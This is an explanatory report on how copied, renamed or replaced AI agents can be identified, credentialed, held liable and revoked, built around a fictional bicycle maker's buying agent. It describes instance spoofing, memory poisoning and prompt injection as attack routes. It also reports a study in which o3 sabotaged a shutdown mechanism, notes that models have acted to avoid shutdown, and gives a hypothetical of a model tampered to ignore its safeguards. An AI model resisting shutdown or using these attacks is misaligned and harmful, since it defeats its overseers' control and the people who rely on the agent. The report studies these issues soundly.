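# Identity, reputation and revocation for AI agents that can be copied, renamed or replaced

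## How an AI agent is built, and what changes when it is renamed, copied or replaced

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using instructions, tools, a memory and software that connects them. Its operator is whoever runs it, and its principal is whoever it acts for. Often the two are the same company. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that already make real transactions between companies, mostly without a person watching. If one of these agents pays a false invoice and its operator replaces it before anyone notices, who or what is responsible for the loss?

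An agent cannot be held legally responsible because it has no legal personhood, so a person or company has to be. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. After a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents at all. Replacing an agent also may not remove a fault. The new agent may share most of its parts with the old one, and if the fault is in a shared part, the new agent has it too.

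### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines as the parameters that determine how the model generates its outputs. An operator who rents a model never holds its weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and alter them outside the developer's control.

The five parts of an agent's configuration are the model's weights, the instructions, the tools, the memory and the controlling software. The instructions, often called the system prompt, are a standing text that sets the agent's role and limits. The tools are systems the agent may call, such as a web search or a payment system, and the memory consists of files that outlast a single task. The controlling software, which engineers call a harness, runs a loop in which it sends text to the model, passes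 on the model's tool calls, and returns the results to the model. An instance is one running copy of an agent. Each instance also has a running context, which is the text the model is working from at that moment.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hosts agents for other companies. Its documentation page *Define your agent* describes an agent as a saved record with a name, a model, a system prompt and a list of tools. The service gives the record an ID and a version number, which starts at 1 and rises with every change. Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a similar saved configuration that the operator calls up by ID. To run the agent, the operator opens a session, which Anthropic's *Start a session* defines as "an agent instance within an environment".

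An agent's ID and version do not fully determine what runs in a session. An operator can open a session with a different model and no system prompt, and it will still carry the ID and version of the original agent. The service reports the changed settings to the operator, but a stranger who knows only the ID and version cannot see them. The version number also does not cover memory or the controlling software, and the record has no field for that software. The controlling software can even change in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a log of everything that happened sits outside the controlling software, so when one copy crashes, another reads the log and resumes from the last event.

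Anthropic's *Session operations* lists what goes and what stays when an operator deletes a session:

| Part | After the operator deletes the session |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Remain on the servers that run the model |
| Instructions and tools | Remain in the saved agent record |
| Memory stores | Remain |
| Credentials in the vault (a store for access keys) | Remain |
| Running context | Gone |
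| Log of the session | Gone |
| Workspace, and the files the agent made there | Gone, apart from files someone downloaded |

Deleting a session removes most of the evidence of what an instance did, but very little of what caused its behavior. An operator can instead archive the session, which blocks new activity and preserves the log.

### Context windows, compaction and handoff notes

A model can use only the text inside its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own output all take up space in the window. Developers measure its size in tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic's largest windows hold a million. Accuracy falls as the window fills, so a model can start making mistakes on a long task well before the window is full.

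The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). The instance then continues from a much less detailed record. In *Context engineering*, He (2026) gave a research agent eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each to compare, and compaction reduced the work so far to 2,783 tokens. A search of the summary for six facts found the three central ones but not the three minor ones, which were all figures from appendix tables. This was a single run, and the search was crude. It counted a question about fruit-fly genes as answered if the characters "60" appeared anywhere in the summary, so the three successes are more doubtful than the three losses.

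The summary's content also depends on the prompt used to request it. By default, Anthropic prompts the model for the state of the task, the next steps and anything learned, but an operator can substitute another prompt. Docker's *Agent Configuration* describes agent software in which compaction is on by default and the operator can assign the summary to a model other than the one doing the work.

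The alternative is to stop the old instance and start a new one. Handoff notes are whatever the old instance writes for the new one, including summaries, task lists and memory files. An agent that takes over a task in this way is a successor. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) came to prefer an explicit handoff document because, after compaction, it was hard to see what the summary had dropped and which assumptions had survived. A person can read the document and question an assumption before the next session begins.

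Notes can save a successor a lot of work. In another test, He had one session read four of the eight documents and save about 3,000 tokens of notes. A later session with the notes read only the other four, while a session without them read all eight. The session with the notes never opened the first four documents, so a mistake in the notes would have gone into its conclusions unchecked.

On Anthropic's service, each session starts with a fresh context by default. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the memory store, a folder of text files, as the way to carry information between sessions. Several sessions can share one store. The service records every change and the session that made it, and according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the operator can return to an earlier version or redact content from the history. A successor may not read everything its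 predecessor wrote. Anthropic's coding tool, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes to itself, whichever comes first. A successor may also read text that its predecessor did not write, because Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises the stored memories, with or without a person approving the changes.

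### Names, credentials and signatures

A name is what people call an agent. Anyone can pick any name, and two agents can have the same one. An identifier, like an account number, picks out one agent or instance. It proves nothing by itself, since anyone who has seen it can copy it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about software requests that include an AI system's name, which any attacker could mimic.

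A credential is a signed statement, which others can check, about the holder of an identifier. It might record that agent 4471 buys for a certain company, up to €5,000 an order, until 31 December. Authentication is checking that a caller is the holder, and authorisation is deciding what the holder may do. Flanagan points out that neither guarantees the other, since a service may know exactly which software is calling and still have little idea whether to allow the request, or may confirm that an agent has the authority to act without learning which person gave it.

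A digital signature lets a stranger check a credential without having to ask the issuer. The issuer has two matching keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. The issuer's software computes the signature from the exact text of the credential and the private key. The stranger's software then uses the text, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. If someone has changed "€5,000" to "€50,000" in the text, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes. The stranger still needs to know that the public key belongs to the issuer. A trusted third party can vouch for that, as happens with secure websites.

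An attacker can attach someone else's valid ID to a different instance, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. One common defence is to include the holder's public key in the credential. Whoever checks the credential sends the caller a random number to sign, and a correct signature shows that the caller controls the matching private key.

A credential does not show that only one agent controls it. Otsuka and colleagues argue that because operators can copy agents freely, nothing ensures that an instance is unique unless its identity depends on a particular piece of hardware. They also cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared access keys, where checking the key does not reveal which agent is using it. A credential also cannot guarantee how an agent will behave, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

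### A running example

Tern Cycles, a fictional bicycle maker, runs an agent named Parts Buyer that orders components and approves suppliers' invoices, so Tern is both operator and principal. The agent pays with a company credential kept in a vault, which lets the agent use the credential without seeing it. Tern runs the agent on a service like Anthropic's. Six things then happen.

1. Tern renames the agent Tern Procurement. The name changes and the version number goes up. The ID stays, and so do the weights, instructions, tools and memory.

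2. Tern moves the agent to a newer model. The ID, instructions, tools and memory stay, but the weights are new, and behaviour can shift with them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context limit approached, and that Claude Opus 4.5, under the same controlling software, did not. Other settings may move too: the level of effort the model puts into its work resets to the new model's default unless Tern specifies it. Sessions already open keep the old model until they end, so for a time two models can run under one ID.

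3. To handle more orders, Tern copies the agent into three instances, A, B and C. They have the same weights, instructions, tools, agent ID and payment credential. Each has its own session identifier, running context, log and store of notes, and these begin to differ with the first order.

4. Instance B approves nine false invoices from a supplier that does not exist, and Tern shuts B down. B's running context ends. Its notes stay, and its log stays if Tern archives the session. A and C go on working, and the payment credential remains valid. Retiring the whole agent record would not stop them either, because on Anthropic's service that step blocks new sessions and lets open ones continue. Nobody at Tern yet knows whether the cause lay in the model, the instructions, a deceptive email or B's notes.

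5. Tern starts a replacement, D, from B's notes. The session identifier, log and running context are new. The weights, instructions, tools and payment credential are the ones B had, and so are the notes, one of which lists the false supplier as already checked. Anthropic warns of this route: if an attacker gets malicious text into a memory store, later sessions read it as trusted memory.

6. Tern joins an online marketplace for parts under a new name, Northgate Components. Nothing inside the agents changes, and the same company owns them. Sellers on the marketplace see an unfamiliar name, a new account identifier and an empty record.

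Whether D is the same agent as B, or A the same as the original Parts Buyer, depends on one's theory of sameness. The people affected by the nine invoices have more immediate questions to answer.

### Who needs to know what

Tern, as operator, has to decide what to repair and what to switch off, so it needs to know which of its running instances contain the part that failed. It is in the best position to find out because it can compare versions and read the logs and the history of the notes, if it kept them. A, C and D all have the fault if it was in the instructions, but only D has it if it was in B's notes.

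A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent from outside, such as a marketplace seller who has just received an order from Northgate Components. The seller wants to know whether the buyer will pay and who will cover the loss if it does not. Knowing that the agent runs on a newer model than it did last month would help very little with that. The seller has a name, perhaps a credential, and any past record linked to them. After the sixth event, no past record is linked to them.

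An investigator, who may work for a regulator, an insurer or a court, later starts from the invoices and tries to establish which instance approved them, how it was configured at the time, and on whose authority it acted. Chan and colleagues warn that an investigator may not know whom to investigate. Even if the trail leads to Tern, A, B and C share the same agent ID and version, and the session identifier that separates them points to a log that Tern was free to delete. The history of B's notes would survive the deletion, but it contains only what B wrote down.

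## What makes two agents the same agent

"Same" can mean the same kind or the same individual. Two bicycles of one model are the same kind, while one bicycle before and after a repaint is the same individual. The two meanings are easy to confuse with AI agents because a copy can match the original bit for bit. Which agent approved Tern's nine false invoices is a question about individuals. Answering it means deciding whether A, B and C are one agent or three at a single moment, and whether D, which Tern started from B's notes, is the same agent as B over time.

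Most philosophical work on what makes two agents the same asks where a language model's mind would be, if it has one. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Counting (on) large language models* (2026) that much of the literature assumes an answer to what counts as one system but has no framework for counting, and they propose four levels at which to count. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) and acknowledge that no single one may prove clearly correct, because people ask the question for different reasons. Their candidates are useful here whether or not agents have minds.

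The table applies seven criteria to the six events at Tern.

| Criterion | 1. Renamed: same agent? | 2. New model: same agent? | 3. Are A, B and C one agent? | 4. B shut down: does the agent that erred still exist? | 5. Is D the same agent as B? | 6. New marketplace name: same agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same running instance | Yes | No, once old sessions end | No | No | No | Yes |
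| Same persona | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, in A and C | Yes | Yes |
| Same configuration | Yes | No | Until their notes differ | Only in storage | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous memory | Yes | Yes | Each continues the original | In part, as notes | In part, through notes | Yes |
| Same account or key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven agree only about the renaming.

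### Weights and running instances

A developer rents one model to many customers. If having the same weights made two agents the same, Parts Buyer would be the same agent as a student's homework helper and millions of unrelated sessions, and it would have committed any fraud that one of them committed. Beckmann and Butlin also list three reasons that the philosopher David Chalmers gives against treating the model as the individual. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere; unlike a running copy, it does not change during a conversation; and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs and desires describes it.

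Successive turns of one conversation may be handled by servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may work on many conversations at once. A running instance is therefore not a program on a particular machine. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread. On that view, the entity survives a change of model if the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a new individual begins at that point, because the new model cannot use the internal results that the old one stored as it processed each word. Later steps rely heavily on these results. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000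 separate links to earlier positions. The stored results can include something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. Suppose another model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the text but has to compute its own results, and it may well end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model resumes on another server, it recomputes nearly identical results and the plan survives.

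The instance criterion is useful to Tern because it separates B from A and C, which never approved the false invoices. But instances are short-lived. If Tern opens a new session each morning, no buying agent is ever more than a day old, and Tern can make a faulty agent cease to exist by closing its session. D would then count as a new agent with no history, even though it started from B's notes.

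### Persona, configuration and memory

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that can be described as a character, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. There is some evidence that personas have a basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open-weight models play 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 of the thousands of available dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation in internal activity among the roles.

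Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small test on one of the three models, Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious, and altered the stored results from its own turns by about 15%, towards the ordinary assistant persona, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the alteration and "language model" all ten times with it. This is one model and one conversation, but it suggests that an agent's persona depends partly on the persona it had earlier in the session. A persona can therefore drift during a session while the weights, the instructions and the ID stay the same.

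If an agent had to keep the same persona to remain the same agent, a drift like that would replace one agent with another halfway through an order. People do not usually judge human identity this way. After an iron rod passed through the railroad worker Phineas Gage's brain, his acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but the standard view is that he was the same man with a changed personality.

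The criterion also treats plainly separate agents as the same. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) discusses users who recognise an unfamiliar reply as typical of Claude, and argues that different bearers can have the same character. Another model or a human parodist can imitate Claude, much as a guitarist can play in David Gilmour's style without being Gilmour. Claude can also follow an instruction to write quite unlike itself. A fraudster's agent that copied Parts Buyer's manner would pass as Parts Buyer on this criterion.

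Configuration is a better guide to behaviour, but as a test of sameness it is either too strict or too vague. Configuration includes memory, so if every change counts, Parts Buyer becomes a new agent whenever it saves a note. If small changes do not count, somebody has to decide how many add up to a new agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one at a time until none of the originals remain. Even an exact match is not enough, because by this test a thief who copied Tern's entire configuration and used it to buy parts for a rival would be running the same agent as Tern.

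Continuous memory handles gradual replacement well, since the parts can change as long as each stage remembers the one before. The idea has a long history in the philosophy of personal identity. Arbel and colleagues trace a related approach, in which mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way, back to John Locke. Continuous memory fails as a test when an agent is copied. A, B and C each continue the original Parts Buyer. If A and B are both the original, they must be one agent, yet B approved nine false invoices and A approved none.

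The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the same problem with a robot whose owner installs its backup in a new body before the old one fails. In *New in Draft*, he calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters" and argues that they challenge any ethical system based on individual rights, because those systems need stable, countable persons. Agents can merge as easily as they split. Tern could have A and C share one memory store. It could also wipe B's notes or load them into an unrelated agent, so a memory test would let the operator decide whether the culprit still exists.

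### Accounts and principals

An account or key is the easiest thing for an outsider to check. A, B, C and D all pay with one company credential, so they look like one buyer to a supplier. But Tern could change the model, instructions, tools and notes behind that credential, and every check would still succeed. The criterion also fails when Tern appears on the marketplace as Northgate Components, because the unchanged agents then count as new.

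*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) compares an agent's reputation to the credit score of a person with dissociative identity disorder. The score attaches to the person's name, but the identity that takes out a loan may not be the one that repaid the last. Courts have struggled for more than a century over which identity committed an offence and whether one can bind another by contract, and they have not settled the matter. The paper uses the comparison to argue that reputation systems cannot work for agents, which it considers a harder case because they do not even share a body. Agents are easier in one respect, however, because an operator can log every change it makes to the agent behind an account, while nobody logs a patient's changes of identity.

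The same-principal criterion gives a stable answer for all six events because it ignores everything about the agents themselves. Under it, Parts Buyer and a chatbot that answers Tern's customers would also be the same agent. The criterion doesn't help an engineer at Tern find a fault, but it may be all that a seller with an unpaid bill needs.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and philosophers, open their article with a story set in 2030. Your Claude app offers to speed up your home internet, and you accept. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines your router and the access points nearby. Alexa, which runs your home automation, coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that it can improve your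 connection by 60% and offers you the details, which you decline.

Three months later, two FBI agents visit you. Your network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. You ask Claude to find out what happened. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and at some point an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. The Qwen agents ceased to exist months ago, MeshBoost maintains that its AIs only pass on what users provide, and nobody claims the Claude that approved the route. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in the story. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent because they began as identical copies, or eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

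The story raises two problems. The first is establishing thin identity, the link from an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation. An investigator would have to find out who was behind build 3847.20b. In one version that Arbel and colleagues suggest, a single user had tampered with GPT-7 so that it ignored its safeguards, and used it to build a network of hijacked computers. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and they led an innocent Claude into a trap. An investigator who stopped at the name "Claude" would blame the wrong people. Anyone who might be liable may also confuse the trail on purpose, since they have a reason to hide and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

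Thick identity means singling out an agent as a lasting unit that has coherent goals and can be sanctioned. Here the investigator would have to sort the Claudes, the GPTs, the Qwen agents and the rest into groups that pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues do not require agents to be conscious or to be persons, only to behave as though they were pursuing goals.

### The case for sanctioning agents themselves

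If every agent's action led back to a person or a company, it might seem enough to hold that person or company liable. Arbel and colleagues disagree, and their argument has three premises:

1. Principals often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do.
2. Sanctions on agents could change what agents do.
3. Sanctions work only if they fall on a stable target that matches the agent's goals.

They conclude that the law needs thick identity as well as thin.

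Arbel and colleagues argue that a principal often cannot foresee or prevent the harm its agent does. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should be liable if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it. Often, though, the company could not have known, and it cannot watch every employee all the time. The employee can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. An AI agent's goals, they argue, come from a mixture of its training data, several kinds of reward in training, the system prompt, the user's request and the situation, and nobody knows exactly what the mixture will produce. A principal who checked every decision would lose the benefit of having an agent.

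Arbel and colleagues cite several legal scholars who would keep all duties with humans and firms. Jack Balkin sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings when a machine causes harm. Ryan Calo sees little to gain from pretending that robots have intentions. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial arrangements already restrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. Maarten Herbosch adds that agents are limited and need constant human consultation. Arbel and colleagues reply that Herbosch's point is already dated, because agents complete long software tasks unaided.

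The Wal-Mart comparison is weaker than it looks because Tern can rewrite Parts Buyer, whereas Wal-Mart cannot rewrite an employee. Tern also could have required a person to approve each new supplier without foreseeing the nine false invoices. A rule that made Tern pay for any harm to others, even when it had not been careless, would give it a reason to do so. The premise is more convincing where no principal can be made to pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to cover its server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies, which leaves no owner to sue if it then causes harm.

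**Response to sanctions.** Agents already adjust to obstacles. If a tool fails, they look for another, and if old hardware slows a job, they may move the work elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine or the loss of assets would be another obstacle, which an agent good at pursuing its goals would avoid. They have built an interactive simulation in which real language models face legal penalties that change.

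Arbel and colleagues argue that a sanction can work even if agents feel no fear or pain, because it only has to get in the way of the agent's goal. Hu and colleagues raise a harder problem. A model's weights do not change while it is in use, so the agent learns nothing from a penalty unless the lesson is kept some other way. For example, B no longer exists, so if Tern fined it today, D would know only if someone added the fine to D's notes. A penalty could still deter an agent that reads about it before acting, as agents do in the simulation. The simulation is weaker evidence about a fine that arrives three months after the instance has ended.

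An agent also needs something to lose. Parts Buyer owns nothing, so Tern would pay any fine. To address this, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that has its own property, is run by AIs and is owned by humans.

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the law needs a stable target. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If instead both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and she may hand Betty her money before a court can seize it. Courts have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so they need to know what each twin wants.

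That may be asking too much. Arbel and colleagues themselves list six difficulties: swarms, teams that mix several companies' models, the gradual replacement of parts, agents that last only minutes, copying, and the limits of what an observer can learn. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet reliably read those goals from the weights.

Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. A ship has no goals to coordinate and cannot be deterred, but arresting it works because it raises money for the victim and gives the owner a reason to appear. Compensation therefore needs a stable target but not thick identity. The comparison is imperfect because there is only one of each ship, while a court that seized one copy of an agent might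 leave others running.

### Experiments on identity boundaries

Whether agents are more like the first pair of twins or the second depends on what they treat as themselves. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models have acted to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the promise can reassure a model only if what Anthropic preserves shares the model's goals. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own goals, preserving the weights does not keep that agent in existence.

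In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues tested whether models can adopt different identity boundaries. They distinguish six, which Loi lists as the weights, the instance, a collective of instances, a lineage, a character, and the whole system of model and surrounding software. They found that changing the boundary a model is given can change its behaviour. Loi cautions that even if a model adopts a boundary, this does not show that the boundary is the true one.

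In an experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues describe, a small change in wording affected how much OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown. The model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The original instruction told the model to let itself be shut down. When the researchers reworded it to refer to the machine instead, o3 resisted less, though other models did not show this effect. Telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again had a smaller effect, but it consistently raised resistance among the models that had already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend something like self-interest to their copies, though the models may simply have read the new wording as a hint about what the task required.

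A model's behaviour can also change with what it is told about the other party. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a game of 20 rounds. In each round, both models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally between them. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so each did better by keeping its points, although their combined total was highest if both gave everything. In some games the instructions called the opponent "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. The study ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

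When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models gave less if they believed they faced themselves. The average drop ranged from 0.4 points for Claude to 2.8 for Qwen3. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, they gave more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. (One passage in the paper has the selfish pairs giving less, but its own averages show the opposite.)

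These effects were fragile. Long and Teplica repeated the study with reworded instructions, without restating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and without asking for reasons. No average difference then exceeded 1.3 points, most were under half a point, and the direction varied. The repeated reminders may have influenced the first study, since one of Claude's responses included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder". The experiment changed the opponent's supposed identity but not the model's idea of itself, so it is indirect evidence about boundaries.

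All this complicates the third premise. If a sentence in a prompt can change which copies an agent acts to protect, an operator can change which copies a legal penalty should target, even after they have been identified. For example, Tern could tell B that A and C will carry on its work, and a threat to shut down B might then have less effect.

### The right criterion depends on the purpose

Leibo and colleagues suggest asking which obligations are useful to assign to an AI, and how others can identify it and hold it to them, instead of searching for what it really is. The same approach works for deciding whether two agents are the same, because assigning blame, predicting behavior and granting access each require something different.

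For assigning blame, it is best to treat two agents as the same if they have the same principal. The principal can pay, and it stays the same when the agent is copied, replaced or renamed. An investigator still has to identify the instance to establish what happened, but the instance has no money and may no longer exist. If courts began to sanction agents directly, they would also need to group instances by their goals, and there is no reliable way to do that.

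For predicting behavior, two agents count as the same if they share a configuration, including memory, because they are then likely to make the same kinds of mistakes, whoever owns them. A counterparty usually cannot see the configuration and may have to rely on persona, which is easier to observe but also easier to fake.

For access control, the practical choice is to identify an agent by its account or key, because a payment service can check a key before acting but cannot check a character or a goal. If Tern wants to be able to cut off B without stopping A and C, each instance needs its own key.

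Tern is responsible for D, as it was for B. D is likely to repeat B's mistake because it has B's configuration, including the note about the false supplier, and it can pay because it uses the same credential. Tern can accept the loss, correct the note and suspend the credential without deciding whether D is B.

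## Identifiers and credentials for AI agents

In 2024, when nothing in common use could identify a single AI agent, Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance its own ID. Access keys identified users or devices, user accounts separated customers' activity, and a model's published documentation applied to everyone who used the model.

### Why the ID belongs to an instance

Chan and colleagues attach each ID to an instance, which they define as a context window together with the user who opened it. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. They chose the instance because sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example when a user gives unusual instructions, an attacker hijacks the session, or the session malfunctions. Sessions also don't affect each other unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. A seller dealing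 with one instance would therefore learn more from that instance's history than from another's.

The seller would still learn something from B's history, because A and B have the same weights and instructions. The ID therefore has one part for the system and one for the instance. A safety test of the model belongs with the system part, and a complaint about one session belongs with the instance part.

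Copying and restarting need rules of their own, and Chan and colleagues suggest these:

- A saved session that the user reopens keeps its ID, since its earlier incidents still bear on how it will behave.
- If a user has the model answer one message twice and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID.
- Several instances combined into one get a new ID, because the originals may go on running.
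- A new or retrained model gets a new system identifier.

Under these rules, moving Parts Buyer to a newer model would change the first part of its ID, and copying it would produce three different second parts. D would get a new ID because Tern gave B's notes to a new session instead of reopening B's. D's ID could include a link to B's, but someone would have to record the link.

### What an ID contains and who issues it

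An ID contains an identifier and attributes, meaning any information that might matter to someone dealing with the instance. Chan and colleagues list four kinds of attribute: past behaviour, such as incidents; fixed properties, such as test results; context, such as the system prompt or memory; and relationships to other instances. They would start with a description of the system, a database of its incidents, and links to the instances it came from or created.

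An incident record might cover one instance, one user, every hospital that used a particular version of a model, or all versions. Chan and colleagues give the analogy of an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance records of that aircraft and of the systems inside it.

Not everyone should see all of this information. A bank might see the identifier and the incident record, while only a government authority could see who the user is. A system prompt may contain private details, so the issuer could disclose only whether the prompt contains a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its limits). Records might also have to be kept after the instance is gone, as banks keep records of closed accounts.

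In the basic version, the company that hosts the AI system issues the ID. It can do this automatically whenever a user opens a session, and the ID then travels with every request the agent sends to another service. A seller who receives one can rely on it only if four things are true:

1. Nobody altered the ID on the way.
2. The company named as the issuer really issued it.
3. It belongs to the instance that is calling.
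4. The seller trusts the issuer.

Existing technology covers the first three. Encrypted web connections prevent alteration, and a digital signature confirms the issuer. For the third, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, which can bind an ID to a particular output. They leave the fourth aside as a social question.

An ID that meets all four conditions can still contain mistakes. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety document it published with the first version. An ID linked to that document would have contained outdated information even with a valid signature.

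### What the IDs would be used for

Chan and colleagues work through three hypothetical cases. In the first, a user's shopping agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service has the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and report it to the host. The host receives several reports about the same ID and can shut the agent down, but only if it reads them. Without the ID, each service could still cancel its own access key, but the agent would move on to the next service and nobody would connect the complaints.

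In the second case, a trusted third party checks an agent's history for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads) before another agent shares sensitive data with it. If the third party finds none, it adds a certificate to the agent's ID. If a deceptive email caused B's mistake, this check might have caught it before the ninth invoice. However, the third party would have to read the agent's whole history. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could instead run behavioural tests on the agent and link the results to the ID.

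In the third case, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents, some running on other companies' models, and each makes scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably have traced the computers' network addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. The fraudster could also run agents without IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect their calls.

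### Who would make agents carry IDs

Operators gain little from presenting an ID if nobody asks for one, and dishonest operators would prefer not to. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on the parties that deal with agents. Governments could require banks to obtain an ID before an AI system makes a large payment, much as they already require identity checks on people. Online services could limit requests from agents without an ID and ask for an ID from any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from software. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

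Their precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. It spread without a central authority imposing it, as browsers began to warn users about sites without it and a non-profit called Let's Encrypt issued the necessary certificates automatically. Sharif (2026), however, argues in *Agent Identity Framework* that HTTPS became nearly universal only when browsers, cloud companies and certificate issuers enforced it, and that developers left to themselves adopt security measures unevenly. In both accounts, the pressure came from companies that controlled a point of access. For Tern's agents, those would be the model's host, the payment company and the marketplace.

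Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in settings where an AI system can do a lot of harm, rather than using IDs everywhere. Their two examples are large financial transactions and services that let an AI system contact people, such as telephone and messaging services. Even there, they would give an agent without an ID some access. Parts Buyer would be an obvious candidate for an ID because it spends thousands of euros at a time, while an agent that only looks up the weather would not.

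### Limits and objections

Chan and colleagues concede that their proposal has several limits. People may ignore IDs, as they ignore browser warnings. An operator can lend an ID to someone else, or use it to buy something and pass the goods on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. If an attacker forges an ID, investigators may accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong, so an ID should never be the only evidence. The proposal also relies on hosts to issue IDs, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no host. Unless a service like Let's Encrypt appears for agents, that person must either rent a model or accept being shut out.

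**Surveillance.** To certify that an agent is safe, an issuer has to know its instructions, memory and task. For a personal agent, that can include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A government that controlled the issuer would have a detailed, continuous record of its citizens' lives. It could also exclude someone from every service that requires an ID by refusing to issue one. Most of the world's people do not live in liberal democracies, so good oversight in a few countries would not protect them.

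The basic proposal from Chan and colleagues has no central issuer and does not require anyone to certify an agent's contents. A random identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user. But they acknowledge that a host may keep a list matching IDs to accounts, and that a government could demand that list. They also expect that agents without IDs could become so disadvantaged that users would have no real choice about using IDs.

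A random identifier can reveal a lot once several services compare what they know about it. Flanagan gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of these details, but a shared identifier could let companies combine them. Giving the agent a different identifier for each service would make this harder, but it would also undermine the first of the three uses, in which a host acts because several services have complained about the same ID. Pseudonymous identifiers, which a trusted party can trace back to a person when there is cause, are one attempt at a compromise.

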